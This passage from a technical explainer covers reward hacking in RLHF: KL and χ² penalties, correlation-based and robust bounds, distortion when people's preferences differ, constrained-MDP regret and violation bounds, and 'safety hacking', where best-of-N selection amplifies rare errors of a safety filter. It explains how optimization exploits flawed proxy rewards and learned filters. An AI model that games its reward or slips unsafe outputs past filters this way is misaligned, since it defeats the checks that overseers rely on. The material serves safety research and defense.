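| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty ended below the reference policy in every task. In the insulin task, the KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but did not improve on the reference policy, while the χ² penalty on occupancy recovered most of the possible gain. Much of that advantage came from applying the penalty to occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. In RLHF, where occupancy makes no difference, the χ² penalty led by 0.13, which is less than the KL method's standard deviation of 0.27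 between runs.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, so they show what a penalty can do when someone can check the true reward. The RLHF result also depends on treating the larger reward model as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on that model because they found that it, too, could be hacked.

### Finding the correlation

A developer can calculate or estimate everything needed to check whether the bound is positive, except r. The scale of the true reward affects the size of the guaranteed improvement but not its sign. An underestimate of r is safe, because the bound gets weaker as r falls, but an overestimate can make the bound positive for a policy that lowers the true reward. If the developer in the three-response example believed that r was 0.98, the policy with the best bound would always give C. The bound on the improvement would be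 about 0.44, but the true reward would fall by 0.54, to zero.

Such a mistake could easily happen. Suppose the developer has experts score 100 responses from the reference policy for their true quality. There is a 37 percent chance that C does not appear among them. The two rewards rank A and B in the same order, so the correlation estimated from those two points alone is exactly 1, and the penalty vanishes. A test of a learned safety filter can fail in the same way if it never samples the rare cases the filter gets wrong.

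Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction e of the true reward's variance, its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − e. In the example, the fraction is about 0.58, which guarantees a correlation of only about 0.42. Applying this result requires measuring error against the true reward rather than against annotators' judgments, which may share the reward model's mistakes.

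In RLHF, the relevant correlation between the learned and true rewards is among responses to the same prompt, since a policy can change its responses but not the prompts it receives. A correlation that pools responses to different prompts depends partly on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. It might also be high only because some questions are easier to answer.

### Why the benchmark is the reference policy

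The bound compares the learner with the reference policy because the correlation is informative only about behavior that this policy shows. If the reference policy never gives the best response, even a correlation of 0.99 provides no information about that response's value. In the example, the best response is 3.0 standard deviations better than the reference policy's average, while the bound certifies an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations for the KL-penalized policy at η = 5. Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee relative to the optimum, but it assumes that the reference policy is already nearly optimal.

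Maximizing the bound cannot lead to reward hacking if r is correct, because keeping the reference policy always gives a bound of zero. But it may not lead to any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound. For every such r, they also construct a problem in which maximizing the bound finds the policy with the highest true reward. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how useful the method will be.

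The χ² term is often the main obstacle. Suppose the two rewards are jointly normal for some prompt, with correlation 0.9. A KL-penalized policy that raises the average learned reward by m standard deviations then has χ² = e^(m²) − 1 and raises the true reward by 0.9m. At m = 1, the bound guarantees 0.48 standard deviations, a little over half of the actual gain. The bound turns negative at m ≈ 1.65, where the KL divergence is only about 1.4. At m = 2, the bound is −1.3, although the actual gain is 1.8.

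Some ways of improving the learned reward produce a smaller χ² than others. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. A formula from Zhang and colleagues implies that its χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about 7.3 for n = 16. With normal rewards and a correlation of 0.9, choosing the best of 16 raises the learned reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the bound guarantees a true improvement of 0.66. A KL-penalized policy with the same learned reward has a χ² of about 21.6 and a bound of −0.29. By n = 64, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement for best-of-n either.

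The problem gets worse as responses get longer. If a new policy changes next-token probabilities enough that each token multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.05, then χ² is about 17,000 after 200 tokens. With r = 0.9, the learned reward would have to rise by 57 standard deviations before the bound certified anything. This kind of guarantee seems most useful when the reference policy is already capable and training only has to make its better responses moderately more common. It is much less suited to certifying behavior that is new to the model.

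### Preparing for every plausible reward

Some of this weakness comes from the derivation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. For each policy, they solve for the member of this set that gives it the lowest value. Their bound, again in standard deviations, is

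true improvement ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where g is the improvement in the learned reward. Part of any policy's χ² comes from favoring responses that the proxy rates highly. This formula subtracts that part from the penalty, so that only movement unrelated to the proxy counts against the policy.

In the three-response example, the new bound equals the actual change in true reward, which is +0.059 for η = 5 and −0.40 for η = 20. With three responses, only two reward functions fit the given mean, standard deviation and correlation. One is the true reward, and the other assigns 0.52 to A, 0.62 to B and 2.03 to C. The true reward is the worse of the two for both policies, so the worst case is the actual case.

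The policy with the best worst case gives B 84 percent of the time and C 16 percent, for a true reward of 0.84. It includes C only as a precaution against the second reward. A developer who knew that no response could be worth more than 1 could rule that reward out and always give B. Liu and colleagues use prior knowledge in a similar way when they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. People can then read the weights of the worst-case reward to help them see what kind of error would hurt the policy most.

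However, the sharper formula does not certify more policies. A little algebra shows that for any policy that improves the learned reward, the two bounds are both positive, both zero or both negative. Liu and colleagues' version certifies larger improvements, but it fails at the same point as the earlier one, at m ≈ 1.65 in the normal example, and it depends on r in the same way. It also gives no protection where the reference policy never goes, because the correlation does not restrict rewards there and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

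In their experiments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected of policies that maximize the worst case. More informatively, their average reward was also higher, and less variable, over a wide range of correlations.

Optimizing for the worst case can also make a policy too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the worst-case value is often the wrong target. It considers every reward whose errors total at most δ over the responses to a prompt. A policy's regret under one of these rewards is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward, and the paper's method minimizes the largest such regret. A plausible reward that makes every response poor lowers the worst-case value of every policy but need not create much regret.

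The two criteria can lead to different policies. In the three-response example, the learned reward's errors add up to 1.2. With δ = 1.2, maximizing the worst-case value means giving each response a third of the time, which ignores the learned reward. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives A, B and C probabilities of 11, 36 and 53 percent, which follow the learned ranking. Following the ranking helps when it is mostly right, but here its first choice is wrong, so the regret-based policy earns a true reward of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the uniform policy and 0.54 for the reference policy. Neither solution depends on how often the reference policy gives each response, so C's rarity does not lower its probability in either one.

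The paper's practical algorithm adds a bonus to the learned reward when a sampled response has a high score but a low probability. It peaked at 1.43 on a held-out "gold" reward that stands in for the true reward. Two standard training algorithms, GRPO and PPO, peaked at 1.27 and 1.20, and maximizing the worst-case value peaked at only 0.79. The experiment supports the claim that protecting against low value can lose more value than it protects. But these are the highest scores reached during training, and a developer who can't observe the true reward wouldn't know when to stop training to get them.

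## Average satisfaction among people who disagree

All the bounds on true reward so far assume that each response has one true value. This is reasonable when people want the same thing and their choices differ only by chance. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard RLHF makes the same assumption by treating conflicting judgments as noisy observations of a common truth. When people want different things, the comparisons reflect many reward functions, and "the true reward" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to combine them.

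### What a single reward model learns

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high family incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

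Suppose that 20 percent of the students have low incomes. A student's utility u(y), between 0 and 1, measures how much the student values response y. Each student's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model, so the student prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b · (u(y) − u(y′))). The number b measures how reliably choices follow utilities and is not a benchmark policy, as it was in earlier formulas. With b = 4.6, a student picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99 percent of comparisons.

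| Response | Utility, low income | Utility, high income | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 51.6% |
| Essay tips | 0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 52.9% |
| Campus jobs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 45.6% |

The last column gives the probability that a random student prefers each response to one picked at random from the three, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The Pell Grant response has the highest average utility, but a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks the essay tips first.

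The scores follow the order of the last column because a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, and in the best fit each response's predicted rate equals its actual one. If the two differed, raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. The average win rate is known as the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

The result also depends on which responses people compare. If the campus jobs response makes up 60 percent of the responses drawn for comparison and the other two make up 20 percent each, the Pell Grant response wins 54.2 percent of the time and the essay tips response wins 53.7 percent. This reverses the fitted ranking of those two responses, even though the students' preferences are unchanged.

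Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition does not hold here, because students disagree much more about the Pell Grant than about essay tips. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can recover the order of average utilities for every population, even from unlimited comparisons.

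### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this problem can lower average utility. They write β for b. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, across populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method learns from unlimited comparisons. The best possible distortion is 1. In the admissions example, a policy that always gives essay tips has a ratio of 0.20/0.12, or about 1.67.

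Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b))

when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. This is close to b/2 when b is large. At b = 4.6 it is 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is about 43 percent of the highest achievable average utility.

The factor comes from the shape of σ, which is steepest at zero and then flattens. At b = 4.6, a utility difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better response from 50 to 99 percent, a gain of 49 points. For very small differences, the gain is about 115 points per unit of utility. Comparisons can therefore give a weak preference 115/49, or about 2.34, times as much weight per unit of utility as the strongest one.

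The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which this matters as much as possible. Suppose 10.5 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.05. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so either response wins any comparison with probability one half. The special response has an average utility of 0.105 and the others 0.045, but a learner can't identify the special response from any number of comparisons. With thousands of responses to choose from, it will almost never pick the special one.

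Collecting more than one choice from each person could help identify the special response. If people in this population made two independent choices, someone who picked the special response over one alternative would pick it over another 56 percent of the time, and this pattern would eventually identify it. Methods that use only overall win rates cannot detect this pattern. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to RLHF and every other method that rarely gives a response that loses to all the others. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for collecting preferences among three responses instead of two.

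### Nash learning as a benchmark

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) searches for the minimax winner among the allowed policies instead of fitting a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF's distortion exactly matches the lower bound.

The proof is short. Write U(π) for the average utility of a policy π, and let π* be the allowed policy with the highest average utility. As the minimax winner, the learned policy π wins at least half of its comparisons with any allowed policy, including π*. By the argument about σ, its win rate is at most

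1/2 + (b/4) · U(π) − (σ(b) − 1/2) · U(π*).

The last two terms therefore sum to at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π) is at most (b/4)/(σ(b) − 1/2), which is the factor above. The argument works for any population and any way of choosing comparison pairs, as long as every pair appears in the data.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, one comparison per person | About b/2 | About b/2 |
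| NLHF | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about b, at most of order b² | Can be exponential in b, or unbounded |

The entries are for large b. At b = 4.6 with no KL limit, the bounds place RLHF's distortion between 3.15 and 5.50, compared with 2.34 for NLHF. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the analysis lets the policy be any distribution over responses.

These are worst cases, and NLHF need not do better in a particular population. In the admissions example, most comparisons favor the essay tips over each of the other responses, so NLHF always chooses the essay tips. RLHF chooses the better Pell Grant response when campus jobs dominate the comparisons.

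### RLHF with a KL limit

With a KL limit, the benchmark is the highest average utility that any policy within a fixed KL divergence τ of the reference policy can achieve. RLHF can do much worse against this benchmark, because the limit may exclude the response that most of the comparisons gave information about.

For example, let b = 10 and suppose that nearly everyone values response Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. About one person in 2,200 values only Y. The average utility of X is then about 220 times that of Y. Both almost always lose to Z, but Y beats it in 5.0 of every 10,000 comparisons and X in 3.5. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward ranks Y above X, even though 73 percent of people prefer X to Y. Suppose also that the reference policy gives X and Y equally often and almost never gives Z. The KL limit prevents RLHF from moving much probability to Z, so RLHF moves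 probability from X to Y.

This example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Z makes up nearly all of the comparison data, but the proof keeps it out of reach by setting its probability under the reference policy below e^(−2e^b), or about e^(−44,000) at b = 10.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues conclude that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the exponential distortion. They study a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards. Over a representative range of penalty strengths, its distortion is of order b · B, up to logarithmic factors. Here B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion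 is at most a constant times b.

This result removes much of the theoretical case against RLHF, at least when developers collect comparisons on the model's own responses. The guarantee may still be weak with other data. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But if the two sources differ by a factor of only 1.1 on each of 200 tokens, B is about 19, and b · B is about 88 at b = 4.6. The result also does not cover every way of choosing pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any b when the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other.

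### A benchmark that moves with the policy

Developers usually set a penalty weight instead of a KL limit, so they don't know in advance how far the policy will move from the reference policy. For NLHF with a penalty, Gölz and colleagues prove that the learned policy has at most the usual distortion relative to any policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as the learned one is.

They explain in a footnote why they do not define distortion by comparing the output only with policies whose KL divergence is no larger than its own. Under that definition, a method that always returned the reference policy would score a perfect 1, because its divergence is zero and it would be compared only with itself. The guarantee for penalized NLHF is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the policy moved from the reference.

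Fixing τ in advance prevents this, but an untrained model can still satisfy the resulting bound. Since no utility exceeds 1, a reference policy with an average utility of 0.5 is within a factor of 2 of every possible policy, which already meets the 2.34 guarantee. Training can also lower average utility without violating the guarantee. Suppose the admissions chatbot starts by giving the Pell Grant response 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time, for an average utility of 0.191. With a loose enough KL limit, NLHF moves it to essay tips and lowers the average to 0.12, but the resulting distortion of 1.67 is still below 2.34.

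### Whether the average is the right target

Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a diverse population. One difficulty is that an average requires a common scale for different people's preferences. Their model uses the same b for everyone, so it treats more consistent choices as evidence of stronger preferences. But suppose the low-income students had half the utilities in the table and twice the b, at 9.2. The choice probabilities would not change, but the average utility of the Pell Grant response would fall to 0.10, and the essay tips would become the best response. Even unlimited comparisons from each student could not show which description is correct.

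A second question is how much weight strong preferences deserve. The Borda count favors responses that many people find acceptable over divisive ones, and Halpern and colleagues note that this can produce bland compromises. Average utility gives more weight to people with a lot at stake, such as the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

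Their experiments show a case where disagreement should probably count against a response. They trained reward models on a dataset in which half of the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 4 percent of the time. A model trained on all the comparisons did so 25 percent of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13 percent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model trained on all the comparisons. Ranking by the low end suits harmful answers better than it suits the Pell Grant, on which students disagree because only some of them need it.

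An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calculates how each person's utility changes when RLHF's policy replaces the one with the highest average utility, and some people benefit. In the admissions example, switching from the Pell Grant to essay tips lowers each low-income student's utility by 1 and raises each high-income student's by 0.15. For the low-income group alone, the best response has a utility of 1 and the chosen one has a utility of 0, so the group's distortion is infinite even though the population's is 1.67.

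*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) compares a policy with the best fixed policy for each group. The paper's algorithm is given each user's group memberships and can use them to choose a response. It attains the b/2 guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows it, the bound for that group approaches 1.

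If we know the groups, we can also see how weak the original benchmark can be. A chatbot that gives low-income students the Pell Grant response and everyone else essay tips has an average utility of 0.32, while the best single response for everyone has 0.20. The chatbot's distortion is 0.20/0.32 = 0.625, well below 1, which was supposed to be the best possible score.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving the four coffees equally often, without any training, gave 1.12. The simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, so b is infinite and the theory gives no finite bound. Losses can thus be far smaller than the worst case, but NLHF, which trains for the whole population,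 still left the worst-off group further from its own best option than no training did.

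## The best policy that meets the constraints

A single reward function lets gains in usefulness offset losses in safety, just as average utility lets one person's gain offset another's loss. If a car earns points for arriving early and loses points for speeding, it will speed whenever the time saved earns more points than the speeding loses. Developers who reject that tradeoff can make safety a constraint instead of part of the reward. The benchmark is then the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit.

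The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. Write V_r(π) and V_c(π) for the expected total reward and cost of a policy π over an episode of H steps. The benchmark π* solves

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use driving as an example. The aim is to reach a destination, and the constraints concern leaving the road, speeding and collisions. The learner does not know the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions in advance.

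Suppose a delivery car chooses between two roads on every trip. The fast road has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the slow road has a reward of 0.4 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. A car that takes the fast road with probability p has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.6p and an expected cost of p. The benchmark policy therefore takes the fast road half the time, for an expected reward of 0.7. Always taking the slow road earns 0.4, and always taking the fast road breaks the limit. As Efroni and colleagues stress, the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random, which is never necessary without constraints.

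### Regret below zero

A car that always takes the fast road earns 0.3 more per trip than the benchmark, so its regret after 1,000 trips is −300. It earns more because it breaks the limit, which the benchmark obeys. Low regret in a CMDP therefore means little without a bound on violations. A bound on violations also means little alone, because a car that always takes the slow road never breaks the limit but earns 0.3 less per trip than the benchmark.

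Theorists add up violations over T episodes in two ways:

weak violation = Σ_t [V_c(π_t) − α]

strong violation = Σ_t max(0, V_c(π_t) − α).

Suppose the car alternates between p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.3 above the limit on one trip and 0.3 below it on the next. After 1,000 trips, its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 500 × 0.3 = 150. Its weak regret is also 0, because it earns 0.88 on the unsafe trips and 0.52 on the others, which averages to the benchmark's 0.70. Strong regret counts only the trips that earn less than the benchmark, so it is 500 × 0.18 = 90.

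A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total strong violation is at most W, at most W/ε episodes exceed the limit by ε or more. Müller and colleagues point out that a bound on weak violation does not limit this number. The alternating car, for example, exceeds the limit by 0.3 on half its trips.

Cancellation is harmless when the constraint limits a resource such as fuel, because fuel saved on one trip can be used on another. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) mentions automated anesthesia as a case where cancellation is not harmless, because a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Weak measures are still in use. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds a "soft" violation, which adds up the signed differences and replaces a negative total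 with zero, so the alternating car would still score 0.

### Why learners swing around the limit

Many practical algorithms turn the constraint into a price. They work with the Lagrangian,

V_r(π) − λ · [V_c(π) − α],

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. A primal-dual algorithm repeats two small updates. It shifts the policy toward actions with a high reward after subtracting λ times their cost. It also raises λ when the expected cost is above the limit and lowers λ when it is below.

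In the road example, the right value of λ is 0.6, the extra reward of the fast road. At that value the two roads are equally good, so λ alone doesn't lead the car to split its trips evenly. If λ starts at 0, the car moves toward the fast road. λ begins to rise once p passes 0.5, but p keeps growing until λ reaches 0.6. By then p is well above 0.5, so λ keeps rising and the car turns back toward the slow road. λ starts to fall only after p drops below 0.5, and p then overshoots in the other direction.

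The average of the car's policies approaches p = 0.5 even though the swings continue. A mixture policy, which picks one of the past policies at random before each trip, can therefore meet the limit even if half of those policies do not. In simulations of small random problems, Müller and colleagues found that changing the learning rate affected the speed of a standard primal-dual algorithm's swings but not their size.

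They damp the swings by adding two terms to the Lagrangian: τ times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) and τλ²/2. The best policy then changes gradually with the price, much as the KL penalty makes a policy respond gradually to errors in the reward. However, the modified problem's solution slightly violates the original limit. With τ = 0.1, the car would settle at p ≈ 0.558 instead of 0.5. A smaller τ reduces this error but also damps the swings more slowly.

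### Bounds on strong violation

Efroni and colleagues avoid the swings by using linear programming. Their unknowns are the probabilities that a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these probabilities, so a standard solver can find the best policy within the limit. The learner solves this problem before each episode, using its current estimates. Every solution keeps the estimated cost within the limit, so only estimation error can cause a violation, and strong regret and strong violation both grow like √T.

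The drawback is the amount of computation. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions and 100 steps, there are about a billion variables. A smaller version needs about a million but has a worse bound. Efroni and colleagues also have algorithms based on the Lagrangian that need less computation, but they could bound only weak regret and weak violation for these, and they left open whether such methods could do better.

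Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer. Their algorithm achieves √T for both strong measures, but it must be given a policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount, called the slack. Their example is driving a race car slowly enough that it never leaves the track. The algorithm first repeats the given policy to learn about the environment, for a number of episodes that can grow like the inverse square of the slack.

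The regularized method from 2024 needs only that such a policy exists, but its strong regret and violation grow like T^0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) lowered the rate for primal-dual methods to √T. Its Lagrange multiplier is zero when the estimated cost is within the limit and jumps to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the largest slack any policy can have.

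In the road example, H is 1 and ρ is 0.5, so the higher penalty weight is 4. A car with p = 0.8 then scores 0.88 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.32, far below the benchmark's 0.7. With this weight, no unsafe policy can score above the benchmark, so unsafe episodes can no longer offset poor ones in the regret. The algorithm has to be given ρ.

| Work | Strong regret | Strong violation | Assumption | Guarantee for the last policy |
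|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √T | √T | Some policy meets the limit | No |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √T | √T | A policy with slack is known, and so is its slack | No |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | A policy with slack exists | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √T | √T | A policy with slack exists, and ρ is known | No |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant | A policy with slack exists | Yes |

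The table omits logarithmic factors and constants. Even where it requires only that a policy with slack exists, the algorithms' settings depend on the size of the slack. Zuo and colleagues also list an algorithm by Kitamura and co-authors that has a rate of T^(6/7) for both measures and a guarantee for the last policy.

The exponents make a large practical difference. Over a million episodes, with the constants set to 1, a strong violation of √T is 1,000, so at most 10,000 episodes, or 1 percent, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A strong violation of T^0.93 is about 380,000, which would allow every episode to exceed the limit by that much.

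Even the √T bounds can take many episodes to become informative. For a problem with ten steps, 100 situations and five actions, the main term in the violation bound of Stradi and colleagues is about 224,000 · √T. A policy can exceed the limit by at most ten per episode, and the bound improves on that only after about 500 million episodes.

Zuo and colleagues get a nearly constant violation by tightening the limit. In episode t, their algorithm aims for an expected cost below the limit by a margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6), which is no faster than the algorithm's possible error shrinks. After an initial phase, the margin covers the error and violations almost stop. The margin also reduces reward, and its sum over T episodes produces regret of order T^(5/6).

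The constant includes the violation from the initial phase, which the proof bounds only by H per episode. This phase lasts at least on the order of H⁹ episodes. For H = 5 that is about two million episodes, which would allow a total violation of about ten million. In experiments with 20 situations, five actions and five steps, the algorithm kept violations near zero while two others swung above and below the limit. But the experiments multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious. They support the idea of a shrinking margin but do not test the theorem's settings.

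### The last policy

Müller and colleagues' regularized method needs on the order of ε^(−14) episodes to guarantee that the last policy's errors are at most ε. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to the order of ε^(−6). For ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, that is a million episodes instead of a hundred trillion.

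Tran and colleagues also extend the guarantee to problems too large for the learner to keep a separate estimate for every situation. This matters for robots, which rarely meet the same situation twice. The bounds depend on the number of features that describe the problem, or on the complexity of the functions the learner uses. The extension has its own realizability assumption, that the chosen functions can represent the relevant values well enough.

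To encourage exploration, all these learners underestimate the cost of actions they have rarely tried, so they can violate the constraints while learning. The bounds on strong violation limit how often and how far they do so, but don't rule it out. Meeting the constraints throughout learning requires further assumptions, such as a known safe starting point.

### Expected cost and cost in a single run

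Bad outcomes can occur even when the strong violation is zero. Strong violation prevents cancellation between episodes, but each term still contains an expected cost, which averages over the possible outcomes of one episode.

Suppose the constraint limits the expected number of collisions per trip to 0.05. A policy that causes one collision in every 20 trips meets the constraint exactly. Over 1,000 trips, it causes about 50 collisions, but its strong violation is zero. A policy that causes five collisions on one trip in 100 and none on the others also meets the constraint.

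If the cost is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a single run's cost reaching c is at most α/c. With α = 0.05, at most one trip in 20 can involve a collision, and at most one in 100 can involve five or more. Someone who needs collisions on fewer than one trip in a million has to set α at one in a million. The theorems would then be hard to use, because a learner needs a very large number of trips to confirm such a low rate.

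### A limit on a learned cost

The theorems about CMDPs assume that the learner observes noisy samples of the true cost. Developers can't directly measure how harmful a language model's response is, so they train a second model to estimate it. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024), a reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harm. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold, and it enforces this limit with a penalty on cost whose weight is adjusted during training.

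Comparisons alone cannot set the absolute level that a limit requires, so Safe RLHF also trains its cost model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, a safe response repeatedly loses to one that is slightly safer. Once there are about two such comparisons for every label, the best fit puts the losing response's cost on the unsafe side of the threshold.

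They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model responded more to wording than to meaning. For example, it classified as unsafe a refusal to help someone obtain government data that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Such errors make a system less helpful, and the opposite error lets harmful responses through.

With a learned cost, the benchmark becomes the best policy among those that meet the constraints under the cost model. If the model assigns a low cost to a harmful response with a high reward, the benchmark policy may give that response every time. A learner that matched this policy would have no regret and no measured violation.

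### How selection amplifies a filter's mistakes

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze this problem for a system that uses both models to select a response. A filter first discards responses with a learned safety score below a threshold b, then best-of-N sampling picks the remaining response with the highest learned reward. If no response passes the filter, the system returns nothing. They define safety hacking as returning an unsafe response that passes the filter.

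In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose C confidently recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the filter passes all three responses. C has the highest learned reward, so the system returns it whenever it appears among the N draws. The probability of returning C is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1 percent for one draw, 63 percent for 100 draws and 99 percent for 500.

Wachi and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate their main theorem. They assume that each draw has a 1 percent chance of being an unsafe response that the filter accepts and the reward model scores above every safe response that passes.

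The general theorem allows safe and unsafe responses to compete. For any score t, let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a learned reward above t. Let u be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe response that passes scores above t and no safe one does, the system must return an unsafe response. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

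(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

With a = 0.001, u = 0.01 and N = 100, this is about 57 percent. A similar argument gives an upper bound. When a is much larger than u, safe responses usually win.

As N grows, the winning score rises, so the outcome depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if unsafe responses dominate at those scores. This means that there are thresholds t, rising with N, for which the expected number of safe draws scoring above t shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe draws above t grows without limit. The filter's overall error rate does not determine whether this condition holds.

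They use a case with only two outputs to show that average accuracy is a weak safeguard. The reference policy produces the unsafe output with probability ε and the safe one otherwise. The filter gives the unsafe output a score of exactly b, just enough to pass, when its correct score is 0. The reward model overrates the unsafe output by a small amount ξ, which is enough to rank it first. All other scores are correct, so the root-mean-square errors are b√ε for the filter and ξ√ε for the reward model, and both go to zero as ε does.

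With N draws, the system still returns the unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which becomes likely once N is on the order of 1/ε. At ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.95, the filter's root-mean-square error is only 0.0095, yet about 30,000 draws bring the probability of safety hacking to 95 percent. With ten draws, the system would return the unsafe output about once in 1,000 prompts. This constructed case proves only that small average errors cannot rule out safety hacking.

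A simulation shows the same effect with a less extreme ranking. Each draw has a 39 percent chance of producing a safe response that passes the filter and a 1 percent chance of producing an unsafe one that passes. The filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe responses that pass have a true reward of 0.2, against 0.8 for the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them are five times as large. Going from one draw to 8,192 raised the share of returned responses that were unsafe from 2.3 percent to 99.96 percent and lowered the average true reward from 0.79 to 0.20.

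### What χ² control can limit

A system can reduce this amplification by staying close to the reference policy. Let κ be the unsafe share of the reference policy's responses that pass the filter. Let χ² measure how far the final policy departs from the reference policy restricted to those responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that

|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)).

The bound does not depend on N. In the three-response example, κ is 0.01, so any policy with χ² of at most 1 gives C at most 11 percent of the time. A policy that always gives C has χ² = 99, and the bound correctly allows 100 percent.

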